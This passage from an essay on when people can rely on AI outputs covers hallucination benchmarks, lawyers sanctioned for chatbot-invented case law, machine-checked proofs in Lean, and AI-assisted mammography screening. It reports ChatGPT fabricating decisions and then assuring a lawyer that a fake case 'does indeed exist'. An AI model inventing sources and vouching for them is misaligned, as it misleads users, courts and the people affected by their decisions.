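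Artificial Analysis's figure comes from a test that measures something close to Hardwig's requirement that an expert should know where her knowledge stops. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains, the test asks factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and models may decline to answer. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate" as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

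This formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59 per cent means that, of the questions the model did not get right, it answered 59 per cent wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest. It does not mean that 59 per cent of all the model's answers are wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In the comparison published with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50 per cent in late October 2026. Two Google models did far better, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent.

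Suppose several models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and differ only in how often they guess at the other 400. For simplicity, assume that they never give partial answers and that all their guesses are wrong.

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Share of the answers given that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 236 | 164 | 72% |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 75% |
| 11% | 44 | 356 | 93% |
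| 4% | 16 | 384 | 97% |

The model in the top row gives 836 answers and the one in the bottom row gives 616, and each gets 600 right. Someone who believes every answer will pick up 236 false beliefs from the first model but only 16 from the second.

Real models show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' list, with 68 per cent of questions right. Its net score, roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. About 76 per cent of the answers it gave were therefore right. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it got only about 59 per cent of the questions right, but that about 93 per cent of the answers it gave were right. This made Carbon the better model to believe without checking, even though Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly.

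Not everyone should prefer the model that guesses less. Someone trying to remember a film's title loses little from a wrong guess, because she will probably recognise the right one when she sees it. A man who wants to know whether he can take two medicines together is much better off being told the chatbot doesn't know than being given a wrong guess.

These percentages do not show how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the test is harder than most of what people ask. It also measures what models can recall, whereas many chatbots can look things up. Companies may also use "hallucination rate" to mean something else, so a customer needs to know what a published rate is a percentage of. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed its figure for GPT-6 Astra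 from 4.2 to 2 per cent on the day it launched the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's guessing rate at 51 per cent.

The differences between models are a problem for Pritchard's claim that generative AI is indifferent to truth. If all generative AI disregarded truth, it would be surprising for one model to guess 59 per cent of the time and another 4 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon mostly refrains from guessing when it lacks the answer, so its behaviour must depend somehow on whether it has the answer. This benefits the user even if the model doesn't care about truth. Pritchard accepts that AI could become trustworthy as an object if developers fixed what makes its answers fragile. Some developers seem to have partly done so, which suggests judging models individually rather than the technology as a whole.

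However, users can't assume that a model's successor will be as good. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88 per cent for Google's leading model in November 2025, so Google's models improved greatly within a year. OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, then rose to 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Artificial Analysis revised its questions in between, which may explain some of that rise. Either way, a person who had stopped checking one version's answers would have had to reconsider when the next version arrived.

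Even at 4 per cent, the user in the example cannot tell which 16 of her 616 answers are wrong. That hardly matters for a pub quiz, but she still needs to check an answer about a drug dose.

### What users do

People who know that chatbots make things up may still rely on them. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, eight students, all computer science graduates, found their teachers more credible than AI but turned to AI more often. Each took part in an interview of 60 to 75 minutes and compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering, one from a human source and one from an AI system. Some explanations were deliberately wrong. The students first saw the pairs without source labels, then in two more rounds, one with the true labels and one with the labels swapped.

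The students trusted teaching assistants for having taught the subject before and knowing where people got stuck, but feared looking incompetent if they asked them for help. One student knew that AI hallucinates but could use it "privately without anyone judging me", and admitted to using it more than was probably wise. Another called it "terrible at math" but still used it at two in the morning, when there was nobody else to ask.

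The study relied on students' accounts of their habits rather than a count of whom they asked, but the students' reasons make sense. Like the climber's doubtful rope, a chatbot that is often wrong may still be the best help available at that hour. The paper suggests that an educational chatbot could leave deliberate gaps in its answers or become less accessible to send students back to human teachers. That might leave a shy student with no help. Its other suggestions seem better, such as linking claims to sources or helping the student draft a question for a teaching assistant.

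Warnings might help users who do not know about the risks. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, published in November 2026, tested this in an experiment with 500 adults in the United States. One group saw only the usual short notice that AI can make mistakes. Four other groups read a series of cards about the risks of language models, with examples of bad answers. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models work. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

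The cards lowered average reported trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific ones lowered it further than the general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference. The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about when to use a chatbot for health questions. Average confidence was instead 3.85 among those who read the cards and 3.97 in the group that saw only the short notice, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

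In the group without cards, people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust more among people who knew less, bringing their level of trust closer to that of the others. Only people who already knew more about AI seemed to become more confident about when to rely on it.

A warning can lower trust without improving judgement. If it makes someone doubt every answer equally, she will doubt the right ones too and may ignore good advice. The experiment could not show whether this happened, because it measured how confident people were in their decisions, not whether the decisions were good. It also used scripted conversations and measured the effects only once, straight after the warnings.

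The participants' written comments suggest why the warnings did not help them decide. Many concluded that people should verify important information, as Pritchard also advises, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

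## Legal citations and machine-checked proofs: when checking can replace trust

Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have put invented decisions before courts in dozens of countries, even though a lawyer can usually look up a decision in a few minutes. Each decision has a name, a date and a reference number, and if she can't find one that a chatbot gave her, the chatbot probably made it up. This check seems to make trust in the chatbot unnecessary, since it hardly matters how often a source is wrong if you catch all its mistakes.

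### Two early warnings

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. The airline replied that he had sued too late under an international treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had only practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be a "super search engine". According to the judge's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue that the claim wasn't too late, without asking whether it was. He then asked for cases that supported the argument, and ChatGPT made some up.

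Schwartz could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca read it for style but did not look at any of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed Schwartz's work would be reliable. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the decisions. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim about one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Its reference number belongs to a different case.

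Schwartz had run a check. He searched for the full *Varghese* decision before his firm gave the court what it said was the text, and failed to find it. He told the judge he had assumed that cases he could not find were unpublished or hard to get hold of. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist".

In June 2023 the judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. Castel punished the two lawyers and their firm mainly because they kept defending the decisions after others had questioned them. He had no objection to lawyers using a reliable AI tool.

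The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is the leading English ruling. A homeless man wanted the council to house him while it reviewed his case, and his trainee barrister cited five decisions that do not exist. She also wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide housing during a review, but the Act says they "may". When the council's solicitor pointed out the five cases were missing, she drafted a reply calling the problems "cosmetic errors", and the law centre that had hired her sent it. A judge ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

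The barrister denied using AI for research, though she later said that she might have drawn on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. The High Court decided that her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not begin any, partly because she was so junior (Legal IT Insider, *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI*, 2025). The judges noted that she could have searched the National Archives' website or gone to a law library (quoted in Keystone Law, *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI*).

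### Why the duty stays with the lawyer

The High Court ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before they advise a client or address a court. This duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI, just as they answer for the work of a trainee. Similarly, under Rule 11 in American federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. In October 2026 a judge in Brooklyn held that a reasonable inquiry requires reading the cases (Greenberg Traurig, *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse*, 2026).

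The lawyer's duty to check can't pass to the tool, because the judge is relying on the lawyer and may know nothing about the lawyer's tools. A builder, by contrast, can use a good spirit level without checking it against another one. The High Court repeated another judge's remark that justice depends on courts being able to rely "without question" on the integrity of the people who appear before them. This is close to what Nguyen calls an unquestioning attitude. A busy judge cannot look up every citation, and she can leave most of them unchecked because the lawyers have undertaken to check them.

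In Hawley's terms, the lawyer's role gives her a commitment to the court, and she can lose her licence for breaking it. ChatGPT has no such role, and a fine would not make it more careful, so if the duty passed to the tool, no one could be held to it.

Lawyers can divide the work among themselves, and courts take account of who did what. In *Ayinde*, the High Court found no fault with the law centre's paralegal, because she had referred everything to her supervisor or the barrister. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports a Delaware ruling that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct, though the judge penalised only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

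Judges face the same temptation as lawyers. In Mississippi, a federal judge's law clerk used an AI tool to draft an order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed statements to people who do not exist. The judge called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 an appeal court removed him from the case, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

### The count so far

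*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, a French legal researcher, had found 2,334 cases involving invented material by 23 November 2026. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so he misses inventions that nobody noticed.

The problem may be getting smaller. Charlotin counted 462 filings with invented material in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, which had not yet ended. He thinks that better AI tools explain most of the fall, and that there were never very many cases. In Canada, however, the number has risen. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate database found 104 Canadian decisions on misuse of AI in the whole of 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026.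 In 83 per cent of the Canadian decisions, the people at fault were representing themselves. Such people are less likely than lawyers to know where to look up a case.

Penalties vary widely. The Brooklyn judge who said that lawyers must read their cases imposed no penalty on the lawyer in front of her, who had broken the rule. A federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact, as Straight Arrow News reported in *Is it real or is it AI?*.

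A trademark case in New York ended worse. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 decisions in one lawyer's brief did not exist, and that he kept filing false citations after the judge had warned him. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer himself to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

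### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody checks everything. A simple rule shows when checking pays. Let *r* be the chance that an output is right and *L* the loss if a wrong one gets through. Let *d* be the share of errors that a check catches, and *c* the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is (1 − r)L. With it, the expected loss is c plus the cost of the errors that the check misses, which is (1 − d)(1 − r)L. The second total is smaller than the first when

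d(1 − r)L > c

Suppose that 4 in every 100 citations from a research tool are wrong, so that r is 0.96. Of those four, one is an invented decision and three are real decisions that do not support the lawyer's point. This error rate may be too low. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, although tools have improved since then. Suppose also that a wrong citation costs the lawyer $5,000, the amount of the fine in *Mata*, and that her time is worth $300 an hour. She has three possible checks.

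| Check | Cost (c) | Share of errors caught (d) | Expected saving, d(1 − r)L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same chatbot whether the citation is right | $5, for one minute | 2% | $4 |
| Look the decision up in an official database | $25, for five minutes | 25% | $50 |
| Read the decision | $150, for half an hour | 95% | $190 |

Asking the chatbot is the quickest check, but it isn't worth even a minute. A second opinion from the same kind of source tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. The 2 per cent is a guess, but experience suggests it should be low. The lawyer in the New York trademark case put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. In Louisiana, a law clerk found false quotations in a lawyer's draft, and the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. The judge then found seven invented or misrepresented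 quotations, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Looking up the decision is worthwhile, but it catches only invented decisions. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* warns that a real decision may not support the point for which a lawyer cites it, and that this error is harder to notice because the source is genuine. Reading the decision catches nearly every error and, on these figures, leaves the lawyer best off.

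Now suppose the tool makes a tenth as many errors, so that only 4 citations in 1,000 are wrong. Every saving in the table also falls to a tenth. Reading the decision still costs $150 but saves only $19, and even the five-minute search now costs more than it saves, so under the rule the lawyer should do neither.

The courts would still insist that she check, and with good reason, because the $5,000 is only her own loss. Castel listed other people whom invented decisions harm, including the opponent who has to expose them, the client who may lose the benefit of real arguments, and the judges whose names are on the fakes. If a false citation costs the lawyer and all of these people $50,000 altogether, L is ten times as large, and the savings are again those in the table.

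The rule can include harm to others, but the lawyer applying it has an obvious motive to leave that harm out. Some harms are also hard to quantify. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes an English prosecutor who decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. Her written reasons referred three times to a decision that does not exist. The boy's lawyers could not discover this until the prosecution service sent them the reasons nearly six months later. The High Court held that the error had not changed the outcome, but few people would think that the prosecutor should have weighed the risk to the boy against the five minutes she would have spent checking.

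The rule also assumes that people act on the result of a check. Schwartz's search for *Varghese* was a good check and gave the right result, but he explained it away and missed the error.

### A result that anyone can check

Some AI-produced mathematics is almost as easy to check as a citation. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a disproof of the nineteenth-century Jacobian conjecture and thanked the AI model Fable for it. The conjecture concerns functions that move points around using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures roughly how much such a function stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, the function is reversible, and so never sends two different points to the same place.

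Alpöge's function, which Smithsonian Magazine prints in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, takes a point (x, y, z) and gives three new coordinates. If u stands for 1 + xy, they are:

- u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (1, −1, 5), u is 0, so the first output coordinate is 0, the second is −1 + 0 + 3 = 2, and the third is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. At (0, 2, −16), u is 1, so the first output coordinate is −16 + 16 = 0, the second is 2, and the third is 0. Both points go to (0, 2, 0), so the function cannot be reversed.

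The remaining step is to confirm that the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere. Monash Lens explains in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* that it is always −2, and anyone who knows some calculus can work this out with patience or a computer, without having to trust Alpöge or the model.

Most important theorems can't be checked like this. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes two proofs of one such theorem, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November. The theorem, VP ≠ VNP, had been an open problem since the late 1970s. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, both are sums of a huge number of products. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant. The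 theorem is that the permanent has none, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the table. That is a claim about every possible method of calculation, so no single example can confirm it.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Gil Kalai discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026), is similar in this respect. The conjecture was that any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron are connected by a fairly short path of edges, meaning one whose length is within some polynomial limit. A single polyhedron could not refute this, because a larger polynomial would always cover it. The disproof, which OpenAI's AI produced, therefore has to show that no polynomial is large enough to cover every polyhedron.

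Traditionally, other mathematicians read a long proof like this line by line, perhaps for months, and everyone else trusted their judgment. The Hirsch disproof and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP are written in a form that a computer can check instead.

### How Lean checks a proof

The machine-checked proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can state definitions, theorems and proofs exactly. The author may find a proof by any means, including guesswork. Lean then expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules.

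If P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A proof of this trivial theorem in Lean can be as short as `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`. The kernel checks it as follows.

1. The theorem begins with "if P and Q", so the proof may assume this. It gives the name h to the assumption.
2. The proof uses h.right. By the rule for "and", the right-hand part of "P and Q" establishes Q.
3. The proof uses h.left. By the same rule, this establishes P.
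4. The brackets join the two parts in that order. The rule for joining gives "Q and P".
5. The kernel compares this with what the theorem says. They match, so it accepts the proof.

If the author had written the two parts the other way round, step 4 would have given "P and Q", and the kernel would have rejected the proof at step 5. The size of the mistake and the author's reputation would have made no difference.

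A proof of a major theorem goes through the same procedure with vastly more steps. Once a result has been checked, later proofs can use it. An AI system can fail a thousand times before it succeeds without harming the reader, because the kernel rejects the failed attempts. The system is like Pritchard's slapdash tax adviser, and the kernel is like his auditor. The kernel catches virtually every faulty step, and running it usually costs far less than an expert's time. By the rule for checking, this makes checking worthwhile even if the author is nearly always wrong.

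### What is left to rely on

The reader still relies on the kernel, which is a program and could have a bug. But it is small enough for specialists to read in full, and other programmers have written independent checkers, so a cautious reader can run the same proof through several. A Lean file is also a program, and a malicious one could damage her machine or tamper with what Lean shows on the screen. To guard against this, she can open the file on an isolated machine and give the finished proof to a separate checker.

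A theorem in Lean also depends on axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three, and few mathematicians worry about them. But authors can add others, and an author who adds the axiom that 0 = 1 can prove anything. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets authors leave a gap in a proof and fill it in later. Readers can check for both problems in a few seconds, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on `sorry`.

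The hardest thing to check is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The kernel can't verify this, because it only compares the proof with the statement as written.

For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Somebody might write it in Lean like this:

*For every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, such that p − q is at most 2.*

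This looks right, but when p and q are natural numbers, which are never negative, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 5 − 11 is 0. If p is the smaller prime, p − q is always 0, which is at most 2. Any two different primes above N therefore satisfy the statement, and there are always two, since Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. A correct proof would take a few lines. The kernel would rightly accept it, and a newspaper might report that a computer had verified the twin prime conjecture, although the proof would establish nothing about twin primes.

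Definitions can go wrong in the same way. The theorem VP ≠ VNP depends on what counts as a method of calculation. If the formal definition accidentally left out multiplication, it would be easy to prove that no method computes the permanent, and nobody would learn anything from it. So an expert has to read the statement and all the definitions it depends on. This is still much less work than checking the proof, because they are generally much shorter, and other mathematicians have often used many of the definitions before.

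A lawyer who only looks up a decision in a database learns that it exists but not whether it supports her argument. Proof checkers such as Lean have a similar limit. Lean can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that it is the statement they wanted to prove.

Verification also does not give anyone an understanding of the proof. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson reproduces the announcement of a two-hour talk by Dana Moshkovitz on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. OpenAI released a Lean version of the proof, but the announcement describes the written proof as not especially readable for human mathematicians.

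Mathematicians sometimes do both kinds of checking. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. The online repository *Erdos90*, by plby, contains a Lean proof of it. Nine mathematicians also worked through the argument and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues. They traced its crucial ideas to earlier work by other mathematicians, which a proof checker doesn't do. Someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is false can rely on Lean, but the mathematicians' paper is more useful for applying the same ideas to another problem.

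### Outputs with no cheap check

The lawyer who has read all her cases may still want to ask the chatbot whether her client should accept a settlement of $80,000. She can check parts of the answer, such as the deadlines and the arithmetic, but she can't look up the advice itself in a database. If the client settles, nobody will find out what a court would have awarded. If he refuses and loses, the loss alone won't show that the advice to refuse was bad.

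Forecasts are slightly easier to check, because the outcome eventually becomes known. But that happens too late for the person who had to decide, and a single outcome is weak evidence. If the chatbot gives the client a 70 per cent chance of winning, neither a win nor a loss would show that the forecast was wrong. Finding out whether the chatbot's figures are calibrated would take many such forecasts.

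The lawyer could check the chatbot's advice by asking an experienced colleague to study the file and form her own view. But that might take two days, and the client would have to pay for the advice that the chatbot was supposed to replace. Otherwise, the lawyer has to go by how well the chatbot's advice has turned out in similar cases, if anyone has tracked the results.

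## An AI system that reads mammograms: reliance shared between doctor and machine

A radiologist who reads mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, can't look up the right answer either. She can recall a woman for more tests if she sees something suspicious, but if she misses a cancer, she may not find out until it appears a year later. A hospital that wants help from AI therefore has to judge a system by its past performance. Researchers in Sweden have measured this for one system in a trial of more than 100,000 women.

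European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The second reading finds only about one extra cancer for every 2,300 women, and many countries don't have enough radiologists to do it. The Swedish researchers wanted to know whether AI could identify the women who need a second reading.

### How the trial divided the work

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the trial, called MASAI, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. It started in April 2021 at four screening sites. Invitation letters told women about the study, and they could opt out at their appointment. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women did. After the images were taken, software randomly assigned each woman to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The radiologists knew which group she was in, but she did not.

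In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On images that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists looked at these images first without the marks and then with them, but they could see the score throughout. They decided whom to recall, but were told to recall the 1 per cent of women the program rated at highest risk unless its alarm was obviously false.

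The AI therefore determined, largely on its own, whether a second radiologist would routinely read a mammogram. A radiologist reading alone could still refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

The researchers intended the scores to influence the radiologists. Cancer is much rarer among women with low scores, so a radiologist who knows the score has reason to be slower to recall a woman who scored 2 than one who scored 10. Lång and colleagues write that they meant "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", whereas the EU's AI Act treats automation bias as something overseers should guard against.

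Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, the scores separated high risk from low risk very well.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

But these are only the cancers that the radiologists found. If they missed cancers among the low scores, perhaps because a low score had reassured them, the table would look better than it should. The researchers had to wait to find out whether this had happened.

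### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

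According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the AI would pass if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers than ordinary reading. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The AI therefore passed narrowly, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases" is true of the women in the trial, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

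The other results were clearer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that with AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got the all-clear. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without.

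The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. In the interim results, the AI group had 60 cancers that had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group, and some cancers of this kind never do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show whether finding the extra cancers helped the women overall.

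The trial gives a hospital like the one in Malmö, where radiologists read all the images, good reason to drop most second readings. It does not support letting the AI read mammograms alone, since at least one radiologist looked at every image. The radiologists were fairly experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. The trial used one AI system with one make of mammography machine. The researchers did not record women's race or ethnicity, so the results can't show whether the system works equally well for different ethnic groups.

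The result also comes from one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. Although that looks like an improvement overall, radiologists who have learned how seriously to take a score of 9 may have to learn it again. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions on them.

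### What happens when the AI is wrong

The MASAI trial compared two groups of women, so its results can't show whether a radiologist missed a particular woman's cancer because the AI gave her mammogram a low score. To study that, researchers give radiologists cases in which the AI's advice is known to be wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2023. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but no such system existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

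These numbers show that experience only partly protects radiologists from bad advice. They don't measure how often AI misleads radiologists at work, where systems are wrong much less often and a mistake can harm a patient. The gap is also between results with good advice and results with bad advice, so part of it may come from the good advice helping.

A study published in July 2026 avoids some of these problems by using a real AI product and comparing each reader's performance with and without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers looked at 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent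 with it.

But when the AI marked something harmless on a healthy woman's mammogram, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these women, up from 21 per cent when they read alone. One likely reason is that a mark is easy to check, because the reader can look at the spot and judge it harmless. When there is no mark, she has to search the whole image, which is the work that the AI was supposed to make easier.

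The eye-tracking results fit this explanation but don't prove it. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. That difference is small compared with the large fall in sensitivity. Perhaps the readers still looked at the cancers but were more willing to judge them harmless.

The researchers suggest that companies should focus on making their systems miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But they add that companies should do this without increasing the number of marks, because readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none.

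Other studies show that AI helps on average. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, were more accurate overall with AI. AI can improve average accuracy and still cause harm when its advice is wrong. In MASAI, the group screened with AI had no more interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) than the other group. Some women may have had an interval cancer because the AI led radiologists to miss it at screening, but at least as many seem to have avoided one because of the AI. This count leaves out missed cancers that were found only at the next screening.

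Doctors also follow bad advice when it comes from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. It harmed their diagnoses about equally. This matters when comparing AI-assisted screening with ordinary screening, because in the Malmö programme the second radiologist can see the first one's decision and may defer to a respected colleague much as she would to an AI's score.

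One way to avoid the problem is to hide the AI's results from the radiologists until they have finished reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case was discussed at a meeting even when neither radiologist had seen anything wrong. This protects the radiologists' judgment but doesn't reduce the number of readings.

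Doctors can also err by relying on AI too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors benefited so little, though they may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

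### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who have grown used to AI may get worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. It concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out possible adenomas, but doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it.

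The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent) before it arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards.

A fall of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. The patients in the two periods may have differed, because they weren't randomly assigned. For example, if doctors began to reserve the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had just become less careful, or whether the effect lasted.

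Even if the loss is real, patients as a whole may still gain. In a separate trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Suppose that AI raises doctors' detection rate by 14 percentage points when it is on, and that getting used to it lowers their rate by 6 points when it is off. Doctors would then find adenomas in more patients overall as long as the AI was on for more than 30 per cent of procedures, though patients examined without it would still be more likely to have an adenoma missed. These figures come from different hospitals, so the calculation is only an illustration.

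Loss of skill would be more serious in breast screening if it made radiologists worse at catching the AI's mistakes. MASAI can't rule this out, because its radiologists still worked without AI in about half their sessions. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms they would read. Radiologists at a hospital that uses AI for every mammogram don't get this practice, so the hospital's results might match the trial's in the first year but be worse by the tenth.

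### How to measure appropriate reliance

If radiologists should neither follow AI blindly nor ignore it, hospitals need a way to tell how well they are doing. Counting how often they agree with the AI won't help, because agreement is good only when the AI is right. Raees and Papangelis review 22 experiments on this problem. Ten of them use a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The doctor gives an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The measures are:

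relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the doctor corrected ÷ all wrong first answers where the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the doctor kept ÷ all right first answers where the AI was wrong

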